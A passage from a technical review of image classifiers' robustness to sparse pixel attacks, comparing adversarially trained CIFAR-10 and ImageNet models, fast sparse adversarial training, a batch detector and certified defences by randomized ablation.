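| WideResNet, Wang | L2 | 95% | 84% | 7.5% | 6.2% |
| WideResNet, Rebuffi | L2 | 92% | 79% | 11.8% | 11.1% |

All nine models withstand most attacks under the norm they were trained for, but their robust accuracy under GRS is only 3.1% to 11.8%, and a better attack could only lower these figures. The sparse tests used 1,000 or 2,000 images per model, so sampling variation could shift each figure by a percentage point or two.

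A model's score under its training norm poorly predicts its sparse robustness. Among the five L-infinity-trained models, the two WideResNets have the highest L-infinity scores and the lowest robust accuracy against sparse attacks. XCiT, a vision transformer, has one of the lowest L-infinity scores and the highest robust accuracy against sparse attacks. With so few models, spread across three architectures, we can't conclude that better L-infinity robustness causes worse sparse robustness. The four L2-trained models show no clear pattern.

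### Why L2 training might transfer better

If the loss is approximated as linear, either kind of training should give some protection against sparse attacks. Training on the steepest L-infinity step penalises the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and training on the steepest L2 step penalises the gradient's Euclidean length. No entry's absolute value can exceed either quantity, so reducing either one limits how much an attacker can gain by changing a single input coordinate.

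However, L-infinity training penalises the gradients (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) equally because their entries have the same sum, even though an attacker who can change one entry gains four times as much from the first. L2 training penalises the first more because its length is 4, compared with 2 for the second. This suggests that L2-trained models should resist concentrated changes better.

The evidence for this on CIFAR-10 is mixed. The two Wang models have the same architecture and come from the same work. Under GRS, the L2 version has 7.5% robust accuracy and the L-infinity version has 3.1%. The Sehwag pair scores 6.4% and 5.0%, but the order reverses when sAA's successes also count, with 3.9% for L2 and 4.2% for L-infinity. The difference was much larger in Croce and Hein's L1 tests, where L1-APGD left 30.2% robust accuracy on an L2-trained model and 8.0% on an L-infinity-trained one.

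Some measurements in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also fit the argument. The paper reports the kurtosis of the gradient's predicted gain across the pixels that a search could add. Kurtosis is high when a few values are far from the rest. It was 11 to 14 on the four L2-trained CIFAR-10 models and 19 to 31 on the five L-infinity-trained ones. On ImageNet, it was 55 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 128 to 410 for four L-infinity-trained models.

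That support is weaker than it looks. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a kurtosis of 20, so L-infinity training doesn't always raise kurtosis by much. A high predicted gain also doesn't establish a real weakness, because the gradient is often a poor predictor of the effect of a whole-pixel change.

### The number of pixels matters

L2 and L-infinity training give some protection against sparse attacks compared with ordinary training, despite the low robust accuracy at 20 pixels. The table gives robust accuracy under an earlier version of GRS, whose results were always within two percentage points of sAA's in these settings. The L-infinity model is Gowal's ResNet-18 and the L2 model is Sehwag's.

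| Pixels the attack may change | Ordinary training | L-infinity training | L2 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 5 | 5.8% | 45.2% | 59.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 22.5% | 32.1% |
| 15 | Not tested | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| 20 | Not tested | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| 30 | Not tested | 0.4% | 0.5% |

When an attacker changes five pixels, the ordinary network has almost no robust accuracy, while the L2-trained and L-infinity-trained networks still classify about half of the images correctly. Changing ten pixels harms the L-infinity-trained network roughly as much as changing three harms the ordinary one. Where the curves can be compared, the L-infinity-trained network withstands three to four times as many changed pixels as the ordinary network, and the L2-trained network about four times as many.

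The benefit is therefore real but shrinks quickly as the attack changes more pixels. These models would look moderately robust in a test with five pixels and defenceless in one with 30. The 20-pixel budget falls on the steep part of the curve, near its lower end.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norm, because the work behind both robust models used generated images as well as adversarial training, and the extra data might itself help against sparse changes. Gowal's model and the ordinary network at least share the same type of architecture, a ResNet-18 variant. The low robust accuracy at 20 pixels isn't a limit of that architecture, since a network of this type trained on sparse perturbations kept 58.0% under GRS.

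### ImageNet

On ImageNet, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests four L-infinity-trained models and an ordinary ResNet-50, allowing the attack to change at most 20, 50 or 100 of the 50,176 pixels. The clean and L-infinity columns again come from RobustBench, which uses an L-infinity budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. The last three columns show robust accuracy under GRS.

| Model | Clean | L-infinity | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
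|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 77% | 0% | 17.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50, Salman | 64% | 35% | 20.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-50, Wong | 56% | 26% | 16.9% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| ResNet-18, Salman | 53% | 25% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| XCiT, Debenedetti | 72% | 42% | 44.6% | 26.4% | 14.5% |

Among the three ResNet-50 models, L-infinity training raised robust accuracy from zero to 26% or 35% against L-infinity attacks, but only from 3.3% to 6.7% or 7.7% against 50-pixel attacks. Against 20-pixel attacks, Wong's model does no better than the ordinary one.

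Part of the reason is that adversarial training lowered these models' clean accuracy by 13 to 21 percentage points, and an image that the model already misclassifies can't count towards robust accuracy. Of the images each model classifies correctly before the attack, the ordinary ResNet-50 still classifies about 4% correctly under a 50-pixel attack, and the two robust models about 12%. At 20 pixels, the ordinary model keeps about 22% and the robust ones about 30% to 32%. L-infinity training thus made correct predictions harder to overturn, but it also produced fewer of them, so the gain in overall accuracy under attack would be small.

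XCiT is the exception. It still classifies 26.4% of all images correctly when the attack can change 50 pixels, more than three times as many as any of the robust convolutional networks. The comparison doesn't include an ordinarily trained XCiT, so we can't tell how much of this robustness comes from the architecture and how much from the training.

Attacks may also have more trouble finding adversarial perturbations for XCiT. Out of 1,000 images at 50 pixels, GRS broke 50 that sAA missed, and sAA broke 30 that GRS missed. When two strong attacks each miss this many images that the other breaks, a third would probably break more. But after both attacks, further attacks would have to break about 150 more images to bring XCiT down to the level of the robust ResNet-50 models.

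### A robust transformer under an L1 budget

The most favourable result for L-infinity training comes from the unreviewed preprint by Shirian and colleagues, who attacked an L-infinity-trained XCiT on ImageNet with a single run of L1-APGD and an L1 budget of 20. The attack succeeded on 20.8% of the 731 images the model had classified correctly, compared with 89.0% on an ordinary ResNet-50.

The two models differ in architecture as well as training. ViT-B/16, the ordinary transformer in the same study, is a somewhat closer comparison to XCiT. L1-APGD succeeded against it on 63.5% of images, so architecture alone seems unlikely to explain XCiT's result, though ViT-B/16 and XCiT still differ considerably.

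The size of the L1 budget also matters. A budget of 20 lets an attacker change 1,275 of an ImageNet image's 150,528 entries by 4/255 each. Such a perturbation lies inside the usual L-infinity ball, but it still fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 85.0% of the images. Many successful L1 attacks on an ordinary model can therefore stay inside the ball that L-infinity training covers, and a model that resists changes inside that ball will also resist these attacks.

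The same budget is enough to move only 20 entries across their full range, or just over six whole colour pixels. XCiT's resistance at this budget is therefore consistent with its losses when an attacker can recolour 50 pixels.

L1-APGD succeeded on 20.8% of the XCiT images, while SLIDE succeeded on only 6.0% of the same images. A better search could raise the success rate well above 20.8%, because L1-APGD missed many successful perturbations on ViT-B/16.

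### Caps on individual changes

On ordinarily trained models, an L1 attack could keep 95% of its successes with a cap of 32/255 or less on every entry. Shirian and colleagues repeated the experiment on four adversarially trained models, with an L1 budget of 4 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. The table shows the tightest cap they tested that still kept 95% of the attack's successes.

| Model | Training norm | L1-APGD | SLIDE |
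|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | L1 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 64/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10 XCiT | L-infinity | No cap met the rule | 64/255 |
| ImageNet XCiT | L-infinity | No cap met the rule | 4/255 |

The L1-APGD results on the two XCiT models are what one would expect from the geometry. L-infinity training protects a model against many small changes, so the perturbations that still work contain some large changes, which a cap removes. When Shirian and colleagues relaxed the rule from 95% to 90%, two of the eight settings still had no suitable cap. These must be the same two XCiT settings, because any cap that meets the 95% rule also meets the 90% rule. Even with a cap of 64/255, L1-APGD therefore lost more than a tenth of its successes on both XCiT models.

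SLIDE doesn't fit this account on ImageNet, where it kept all its successes at a cap of 4/255. But it had only 44 successes, compared with 152 for L1-APGD. These were probably the images closest to a decision boundary, so almost any perturbation would push them across it. A weak attack that succeeds only on the easiest images can therefore appear not to need large changes.

The two models trained partly or wholly on L1 perturbations fall between the ordinary models and XCiT. Without a cap, L1-APGD succeeded on only 8.7% of images for the L1-trained model and 12.1% for the model trained on all three norms. The caps in the table lowered these rates by 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points.

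The results are also much more sensitive to the threshold on robust models than on ordinary ones. For robust models, the median cap was 32/255 with a 90% rule and 64/255 with a 95% rule, and most settings had no suitable cap with a 99% rule. For ordinary models, the median was 8/255 with both the 90% and 95% rules. The evidence so far suggests that a successful L1 attack is more likely to need concentrated changes on a robust model, but this depends on both the model and the attack.

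### Could a detector catch large changes?

A defender might be less worried about sparse attacks if large pixel changes revealed them. A saturated red pixel in a clear sky is easy to see, and a simple filter might remove it.

An attacker can do a lot to make sparse changes less visible, at least against ordinary models. Croce and Hein's 2019 paper included an attack that does this by accounting for local variation in the image. Shirian and colleagues assessed their capped L1 attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 using LPIPS and DISTS, two learned measures of how different two images look. For L1-APGD, a cap of 4/255 lowered the median LPIPS distance by 68% and the median DISTS distance by 62%, while the attack's success rate fell only from 89.4% to 85.5%. Shirian and colleagues didn't test whether people noticed the difference.

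Robust models may leave the attacker less choice. If only concentrated changes can fool an L-infinity-trained model, its training has at least forced the attacker to use perturbations that are easier to notice. Robust accuracy doesn't measure this benefit, which would depend on a working detector.

*USAD*, a June 2026 preprint, proposes a detector that evaluates a batch of images together by comparing it with a reference set of clean images in four steps.

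1. Pass all the images through the classifier and record the features from the layer before its output.
2. Measure how much the spread of the features differs between the batch and the reference set.
3. Add slight random noise to each image 200 times, and measure how differently the features of the two sets respond.
4. Combine the two measurements. Then shuffle the images between the two sets 100 times, and raise an alarm if the original difference is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones.

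The last step keeps the false alarm rate at about 5% when the batch comes from the same source as the reference images. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the detector flagged essentially every batch of ten images that PGD had perturbed with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The best earlier test in the comparison flagged 75%.

The preprint also tests an attacker who has full access to the classifier and the detector and adapts to the detector. The attacker runs a version of PGD that raises the classification loss while lowering the detector's statistic. The detection rate fell to 81.8% for batches of 10, but was 99.8% for batches of 20 and essentially 100% for batches of 30 or more.

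This adaptive attacker works within an L-infinity budget and can change every pixel slightly. The preprint's appendix includes tests against Sparse-PGD and L1 attacks, but detecting a standard sparse attack is much easier than detecting one designed to evade the detector. The L-infinity results don't show how well the detector would handle such a sparse attack, because a sparse attacker can evade detection in different ways. For example, an attacker using GRS could add the detector's statistic to the quantity that each pixel swap must lower.

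The adaptive test may also be too easy to pass. The preprint lists five iterations for all its iterative attacks. If that includes the adaptive attack, it had very few steps in which to satisfy two aims at once. Sparse attacks often need hundreds or thousands of steps.

Batch testing is a limited defence against sparse attacks because an alarm doesn't identify which images are adversarial, and the detection rate falls as the share of adversarial images falls. In batches of 50, the detector raised an alarm 90% of the time when 40% of the images were adversarial, but only 35% of the time when 20% were. An attacker who needs only one altered image to get through could hide it among many clean ones.

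The test also responds to any difference from the reference images, whether or not an attacker caused it, so a camera with failed pixels could trigger it. An alarm might be useful in that case, but it wouldn't help the classifier label the images correctly.

### Different threat models

The developers of an L-infinity-trained model chose a set of perturbations and trained the model to withstand them, and its scores under that norm show that the training largely worked. Failing against a sparse attack does not by itself make the model defective. Sharma and Chen's images, for example, would not have counted in the contest, so they didn't refute the claim that the contest was meant to test.

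There is also no agreed way to convert between budgets in different norms, so a fall from 67% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 to 3.1% at 20 pixels doesn't measure how much robustness a model has lost. Comparing models at the same pixel budget is more informative, and by that comparison L2 and L-infinity training do help on CIFAR-10.

This defence covers only claims that name the norm and the budget. It doesn't cover the broader claim that a model is robust, or the use of a leaderboard score to choose a model for a setting where dirt, stickers or failed pixels are likely. A small set of pixels can change without altering what a person sees in the image, and L2 and L-infinity perturbations are treated as a problem for the same reason. Among the models tested so far, the one with the highest L-infinity score for CIFAR-10 was one of the two that did worst under sparse attack.

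## Training experiments with sparse attacks

Adversarial training uses examples generated by an attack, so a poor search affects the trained model as well as the test. The usual justification for the method is Danskin's theorem, which implies that training can reduce the worst-case loss by finding the worst perturbation for each image, holding it fixed and taking an ordinary training step on it. Maini and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to PGD, which finds the worst perturbation only approximately. With sparse attacks, the approximation can be very poor.

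### Training against three norms at once

Maini and colleagues wanted one model that withstands L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations. A simple approach is to run a separate PGD attack for each norm and train either on the perturbation with the highest loss or on all three. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), chooses among the norms at every iteration of the attack.

1. Compute the gradient at the current perturbation.
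2. Take the steepest step for each norm, and project each result onto that norm's ball.
3. Measure the loss at the three results and continue from the highest.

The search can begin with L-infinity steps, for example, and switch to L1 steps if concentrated changes raise the loss more.

The MSD model had a robust accuracy of 47.0% on CIFAR-10 against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together, with budgets of 12, 0.5 and 0.03. The simpler combinations reached at most 40.6%. On MNIST, with budgets of 10, 2 and 0.3, MSD reached 58.4% and the best alternative reached 42.1%.

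The L1 steps used the two-stage projection, which often leaves part of the budget unused, so the model probably trained on weaker L1 examples than the budget allowed. The experiment supports MSD as a way to combine attacks, but it doesn't show how strong each attack has to be.

### Catastrophic overfitting under L1

In catastrophic overfitting, a model learns to withstand the weak attack used in training but has little or no robustness to stronger ones. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) describes the usual pattern under L1, L2 and L-infinity, in which the model becomes perfectly robust to one-step attacks and loses all robustness to multi-step ones within a few updates.

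Croce and Hein report that training with standard L1 PGD failed at a budget of 12. They blame catastrophic overfitting, overfitting to the sparsity of the attack, or both. An attack such as SLIDE changes the same number of entries at every step, so a model could learn to resist perturbations of roughly that sparsity and stay vulnerable to others.

In 2021, Croce and Hein trained a model with L1-APGD, which adjusts how many entries each step updates as it runs, and got the most robust L1 model then known at that budget. The training version of the attack ran for only ten iterations and didn't use the shrinking radius. Even so, they suspect that the model adapted slightly to the attack used in training.

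Zhong and Liu tested a model trained with L1-APGD against attacks that limit the number of changed pixels. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80.7% on clean images, 45.9% when sAA could change ten pixels per image, and 16.9% when it could change 20. The L2-trained and L-infinity-trained models in the same comparison reached at most 43.8% and 14.1% under these two attacks. But L1 training still gives limited protection at 20 pixels, where a perturbation can have an L1 norm of 60, five times the training budget.

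### Training under a pixel limit

Zhong and Liu trained two CIFAR-10 models on perturbations from Sparse-PGD. The first, sAT, uses plain adversarial training, which lowers the loss on the perturbed images. The second, sTRADES, uses TRADES, an existing variant that lowers the sum of the loss on the clean image and a penalty for any difference between the model's predictions on the clean and perturbed images.

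In both cases, Sparse-PGD runs for 20 iterations per batch, choosing at random between its projected and unprojected variants. It can change 120 pixels during training, although the test allows only 20. It redraws its pixel scores after ten stalled iterations instead of three, because a short run has little time to recover from a redraw.

The table compares these models with two trained on PGD0 perturbations and two trained under other norms. All six have the same architecture, and the robust accuracies are for attacks that can change at most 20 pixels.

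| Training | Clean | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD, better variant | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (Gowal) | 87.4% | 25.2% | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| L1-APGD | 80.7% | 39.8% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| PGD0 | 77.5% | 56.0% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| PGD0 with TRADES | 90.0% | 61.1% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| sAT | 84.5% | 78.0% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 86.1% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

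The model trained with PGD0 looks robust to PGD0 but has almost no robustness to sAA. Its robust accuracy under sAA is 2.4%, lower than the 5.3% of the L-infinity model, which was not trained on sparse perturbations. Training with Sparse-PGD works much better, but sAT's robust accuracy under its own training attack is still about twice its robust accuracy under Sparse-RS.

The unreviewed preprint *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* repeated the test on 2,000 images and found the same pattern. On sAT, the better Sparse-PGD variant left 75.0% of images unbroken, Sparse-RS left 35.2% and GRS left 34.8%. PGD0 and σ-zero, which follow the gradient without checking each step, left 75.7% and 78.4%. Only 31.9% of images withstood both sAA and GRS. The better Sparse-PGD variant, run for 10,000 iterations, therefore missed adversarial versions of at least 43% of the images.

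### How training can mislead its own attack

The training loss falls whenever the attack stops finding errors, either because the model no longer makes them or because its gradients now lead the attack to harmless pixels. Training reinforces both changes equally, since both lower the loss. A 20-iteration attack is especially vulnerable to misleading gradients because it has few iterations in which to correct a bad choice of pixels.

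Measurements in the GRS preprint are consistent with this explanation. After nearly 1,000 search steps on sAT, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel was −0.29, whereas it was positive on all nine models trained under L2 or L-infinity. At that stage, swaps drawn using the gradient were 0.6 to 0.9 times as likely as random swaps to lower the margin on sAT and sTRADES.

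Zhong and Liu attribute this kind of gradient masking to the non-convex L0 set. Non-convexity may make Sparse-PGD more vulnerable to masking, but the L0 set is the same for every model, so it can't explain why Sparse-PGD fails so much more badly on models trained against that attack. On all four L2-trained models in the GRS preprint, the better Sparse-PGD variant beats Sparse-RS by 2.8 to 5.1 points. No experiment has isolated the cause, for example by comparing otherwise identical models trained with Sparse-PGD and with GRS.

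### Patches that fit the pixel budget

Even sAA seems to overstate these models' robustness by a wide margin, judging by Zhong and Liu's own tests of patch attacks, which can change only the pixels inside a few small squares.

On CIFAR-10, the patch attack could change two patches of 3 by 3 pixels, so it changed at most 18 pixels and stayed within the 20-pixel limit. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, it could change two patches of 10 by 10, which fit the 200-pixel limit used in the ordinary test. A perfect attack on freely chosen pixels would therefore do at least as well as a perfect patch attack, but in the experiments the patch attack did better.

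| Model | Pixel limit | Robust accuracy, free pixels | Robust accuracy, two patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 61.7% | 46.7% |
| ImageNet-100, sAT | 200 | 61.2% | 10.0% |

Each model has the same clean accuracy in both tests, so the tests appear to use the same networks. If so, the true robust accuracy under the pixel limit is at most 46.7% for the first model and about 10% for the second. An ordinarily trained ImageNet-100 model had 4.0% accuracy under the same patch attack, so most of sAT's apparent advantage on that dataset disappears.

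Zhong and Liu interpret the patch results as a failure to generalise to a kind of perturbation absent from training, but the CIFAR-10 training budget already allowed these patches, since they change far fewer than 120 pixels. Sparse-PGD probably didn't find many clustered perturbations, so the model rarely trained on them. Sparse-RS also picks its pixels independently and would seldom form a compact square by chance.

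Training on patches improved robustness to the patch attack. A CIFAR-10 model trained on 3 by 3 patches had a robust accuracy of 72.3% under this attack, and an ImageNet-100 model trained on 10 by 10 patches had 35.8%.

A model trained with a sparse attack needs testing with attacks that search differently from the one used in training. Adding Sparse-RS to the test revealed much of the problem with sAT on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-100 it still left a gap of about 50 points.

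### Why one-step attacks choose poor pixels

Running 20 attack iterations for every update makes adversarial training with sparse attacks slow, so Zhong and colleagues tried a single iteration. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under sAA at 20 pixels fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

Perturbations from one-step Sparse-PGD were scaled down to find out what had gone wrong. If the attack had picked useful pixels but changed them by the wrong amount, a weaker version should have fooled the model. The table shows the accuracy of three one-step sAT models against perturbations of different strengths.

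| Pixels allowed in training | Clean image | 20% strength | Full strength | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77.5% | 69.1% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| 40 | 70.2% | 64.3% | 89.6% | 0.0% |
| 120 | 32.5% | 24.5% | 67.6% | 0.0% |

Weaker perturbations caused some errors, but far fewer than sAA did. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the location of the changes, not their size. They also found that the one-step attack and sAA changed almost entirely different pixels. This is weaker evidence, because many sets of pixels can succeed on the same image, so two good attacks might also choose different ones.

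The models were more accurate on images perturbed at full strength than on clean images. This is probably because the attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the pattern of changed pixels can reveal the label. The model can then learn to predict the label from this pattern instead of becoming robust to the perturbation.

One step is too few, probably because of Sparse-PGD's update rule. The random change first proposed for a useful pixel may have the wrong sign, and the attack needs several iterations to correct the sign and then select the pixel.

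Existing remedies that adjust perturbation size or make gradients more consistent didn't help on their own. Models trained with two of them, ATTA and GradAlign, had 0.0% robust accuracy. Letting the training attack change more pixels increased its overlap with the pixels that sAA changes, but made training less stable and lowered clean accuracy.

### Is the loss less smooth under an L0 budget?

Zhong and colleagues also argue that L0 training is inherently harder to optimise. Suppose an update changes the model's parameters slightly, and the worst perturbation of an image changes from δ₁ to δ₂. If the network's outputs are smooth enough, their Lemma 3.4 gives

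change in the training gradient ≤ a × (change in the parameters) + b‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + c,

where a, b and c depend on the network. The first term vanishes as the update gets smaller, but the second need not. A tiny update can make a completely different set of pixels the worst one, and the training gradient then jumps.

The possible size of the jump depends on how far apart two allowed perturbations can be. The table gives the largest distance for CIFAR-10 under each budget. (The paper's figures for the L1 distance under the L1 and L2 budgets are too low, and the table corrects them.)

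| Budget | Largest L1 distance | Largest L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| 120 pixels | 720 | 26.8 |
| 20 pixels | 120 | 11.0 |
| 1 pixel | 6 | 2.4 |
| L1, 24 | 48 | 6.9 |
| L2, 0.5 | 55 | 1 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 193 | 3.5 |

At the training budget of 120 pixels, the L0 distance is by far the largest. But the bound only limits the jumps and doesn't prove that they occur.

Zhong and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. The curvature was higher for L0 than for the other norms, even with a budget of one pixel, and it rose with the pixel budget. They also compared the training gradients that one-step and long attacks produce. The average distance between the two was 15.8 for a one-pixel budget and less than 0.001 for each of the other norms.

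These measurements support the claim that the L0 loss is rough, but not the claim that the distance between perturbations explains the roughness. Two one-pixel perturbations can't be as far apart as two perturbations under the L1 or L-infinity budget, so distance alone can't account for the roughness at one pixel. The L0 model was also trained with one-step sAT, which overfits catastrophically, while the other three models had not overfitted, so the roughness could be a result of overfitting as well as a cause.

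In L0 training, the 20-step attack normally stops changing an image as soon as the model misclassifies it. When Zhong and colleagues removed this rule, the training gradients became much larger and the model overfitted catastrophically. They ran this test with 40 training pixels because training with 120 diverged. A longer search therefore doesn't prevent overfitting by itself, so the poor pixel choices of one-step attacks can't be the only cause.

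### Smoothing the loss

The proposed remedy changes the training loss in two ways. Soft labels spread the target probability over several classes instead of giving it all to the correct one. A trade-off loss takes a weighted average of the losses on clean and perturbed images, which scales the jump term down by the weight on the perturbed image. TRADES combines both, using the model's prediction on the clean image as the soft label for the perturbed one.

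Zhong and colleagues tested these changes along with self-adaptive training, which uses a running average of the model's past predictions as a soft label, and random noise, which alters some pixels before the attack begins. The table gives robust accuracy under sAA with a budget of 20 pixels. Training used one attack step throughout.

| Training loss | Alone | With noise | With self-adaptive labels | With both |
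|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 0.0% | 0.3% | 29.3% | 43.8% |
| Trade-off loss | 2.6% | 17.5% | 30.3% | 39.2% |
| sTRADES | 31.0% | 46.9% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| sTRADES, with the attack raising the TRADES penalty | 55.4% | 55.9% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

Self-adaptive labels raised robust accuracy in every row. The gain was 29.3 points for sAT and 27.7 for the trade-off loss, neither of which had used soft labels before. The trade-off loss achieved little alone and did worse than plain sAT once self-adaptive labels and noise were both added. The best combination, sTRADES with both additions, is called Fast-LS-L0.

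The ablation is good evidence for the recipe but much weaker evidence for the smoothness theory behind it, which doesn't predict this ranking. By that theory, the trade-off loss reduces the jumps in the training gradient, while soft labels only limit how fast the loss itself can change. Yet soft labels taken from the model's own predictions prevented catastrophic overfitting, and the trade-off loss didn't. Ordinary label smoothing, which gives every wrong class the same small probability, also left 0.0% robust accuracy, although the theorem about soft labels covers it. Using the model's own predictions may therefore matter more than smoothness in general.

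### What smoothing gains and what it costs

With these changes, one-step training comes close to 20-step training on CIFAR-10. All times are for one GPU, and robust accuracies are again for 20 pixels.

| Training | Time | Clean | Sparse-PGD, better variant | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sTRADES, 20 steps | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| sTRADES with both additions, 20 steps | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 72.2% | 66.1% | 65.5% |
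| Fast-LS-L0, one step | 50 min | 82.5% | 67.2% | 65.4% | 63.0% |

Between the two 20-step models, the additions raised robust accuracy by 3.8 points under sAA, but testing with Sparse-PGD alone would wrongly suggest that they lowered it by 9.5 points. The additions seem to make the gradient less misleading, so Sparse-PGD finds more of the adversarial inputs that exist. The better Sparse-PGD variant comes within two points of Sparse-RS on Fast-LS-L0, while the gap on sAT is 39 points.

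The saving in time is larger on ImageNet-100, where one-step training took 44 hours and 20-step sTRADES took 359. With a limit of 200 pixels, robust accuracy was 72.4% for one-step training and 75.8% for sTRADES. On a traffic-sign dataset with a limit of 12 pixels, the best one-step model reached 67.8%, while 20-step sAT with both additions reached 77.6%. All these accuracies were measured under attacks on freely chosen pixels, so they could fall as sharply under patch attacks as those of the earlier models did.

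Training against sparse attacks usually lowers clean accuracy. A similar CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training classified 93.9% of clean images correctly, 4.1 points more than sTRADES, 9.4 more than sAT and 11.4 more than Fast-LS-L0. Most of Fast-LS-L0's drop in accuracy comes from the additions, which also lowered the 20-step sTRADES model's clean accuracy by 7.6 points. On ImageNet-100, however, sAT classified 86.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 83.0% for the ordinary model.

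The effect of sparse training on robustness to L2 and L-infinity attacks is much less clear, because the main experiments on sAT, sTRADES and Fast-LS-L0 use only sparse attacks. Training on up to 120 changed pixels doesn't cover an L-infinity perturbation that changes all 1,024 by a small amount, so there is no reason to assume that these models withstand one. A single model trained with MSD can have some robustness to L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together. Maini and colleagues also describe two versions of ABS, an MNIST classifier by Schott and colleagues (2019). One resists L0 and L2 attacks and the other resists L0 and L-infinity attacks, but neither resists all three. Testing the existing sparse-trained models with the standard L2 and L-infinity attacks would be an easy first step.

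## Proofs that a model resists sparse perturbations

A stronger attack could still lower the robust accuracies measured so far, whereas a certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's prediction for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

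An image without a certificate may still be safe, because the proof method may be too weak to show it. To obtain certificates, researchers can either build a classifier that is easy to reason about or analyse an ordinary network directly.

### Voting on mostly blank images

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, take the first route. Their classifier works as follows.

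1. Make many copies of the image. In each copy, keep m pixels chosen at random and mark all the others as missing.
2. Classify every copy with a network trained on images of this kind.
3. Return the class with the most votes.

Suppose an attacker changes k of the image's d pixels. If the m kept pixels include none of the changed ones, the copy is the same as it would have been without the attack, and so is its vote. Of the C(d, m) ways to choose m pixels, C(d − k, m) avoid all k changed ones. The share of copies that the attacker can affect is therefore

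Δ = 1 − C(d − k, m)/C(d, m).

In the worst case, every affected copy switches from the winning class to another, but the winning class keeps its majority if its original vote share was above 0.5 + Δ.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with m = 45, a single changed pixel appears in 45/784, or 5.7%, of the copies. Eight changed pixels affect 37.8% of the copies and nine affect 41.4%. If a digit wins 90% of the votes on the clean image, it keeps at least 52.2% after eight changes but possibly only 48.6% after nine, so the certificate covers eight pixels.

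Comparing the winner with the runner-up can extend the certificate slightly. If the other nine digits share the remaining 10% equally, each has 1.1%, and the winner leads by 88.9 points. This exceeds 2Δ for nine pixels, which is 82.8 points, so the certificate covers nine pixels.

Levine and Feizi estimate the vote shares from 10,000 copies of each image and use a lower confidence limit on the winner's share, so each certificate holds with at least 95% confidence.

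Keeping more pixels makes the network more accurate but gives the attacker more influence. Even a unanimous vote gives no certificate once Δ reaches 0.5, which limits the number of pixels. The last column of the table gives this limit, calculated from the formula. Misclassified images count as having no certificate in the median.

| Dataset | Pixels kept (m) | Clean accuracy | Median certificate | Ceiling |
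|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 of 784 | 90.3% | 3 pixels | 26 pixels |
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 8 pixels | 11 pixels |
| MNIST | 100 of 784 | 98.8% | 4 pixels | 5 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 7 pixels | 9 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 16 pixels | 34 pixels |

On ImageNet, the median certificate among correctly classified images was 33 pixels, one below the ceiling, so the votes on those images were almost as decisive as they could be. On CIFAR-10, the ablation used to obtain certificates lowered clean accuracy by about 15 points from the 93.0% that the same network reached without it.

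Marking pixels as missing also helps. A concurrent method by Lee and colleagues instead replaced some pixels with random values, so the network couldn't tell which were genuine. Its median certificate on MNIST was four pixels.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) tightened the bound in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*. A true vote share must be a whole-number multiple of 1/C(d, m), so they round the estimated limits to the nearest possible value in the classifier's favour. They found that this rounding made a negligible difference with 50 of 1,024 pixels kept, where C(d, m) is more than 10^85. A better way of estimating all the vote shares together raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at five changed pixels from 61.0% to 63.6%.

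Their more important result is a proof that the bound can't be improved using vote shares alone. If one more pixel can be changed, there is some network with the same vote shares whose winning class would lose or tie. A larger certificate for the same votes therefore requires information about how the network works.

### Checking an ordinary network

Randomised ablation certifies only the voting classifier built around a network. The preprint *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) instead verifies ordinary networks, which classify each image once. A 28-by-28 image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels that an attacker could change, so the method has to rule out many sets at once.

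FocusBranch first bounds each nonlinear unit above and below with straight lines, which gives a simpler network whose margin is never higher than the true one. The lowest value of this simpler margin is easy to find, because the attacker's best choice is the k pixels that can each lower it most. If that value is still positive, no attack can succeed. The bound is usually too loose to prove this for all pixel sets at once, so FocusBranch then splits the problem.

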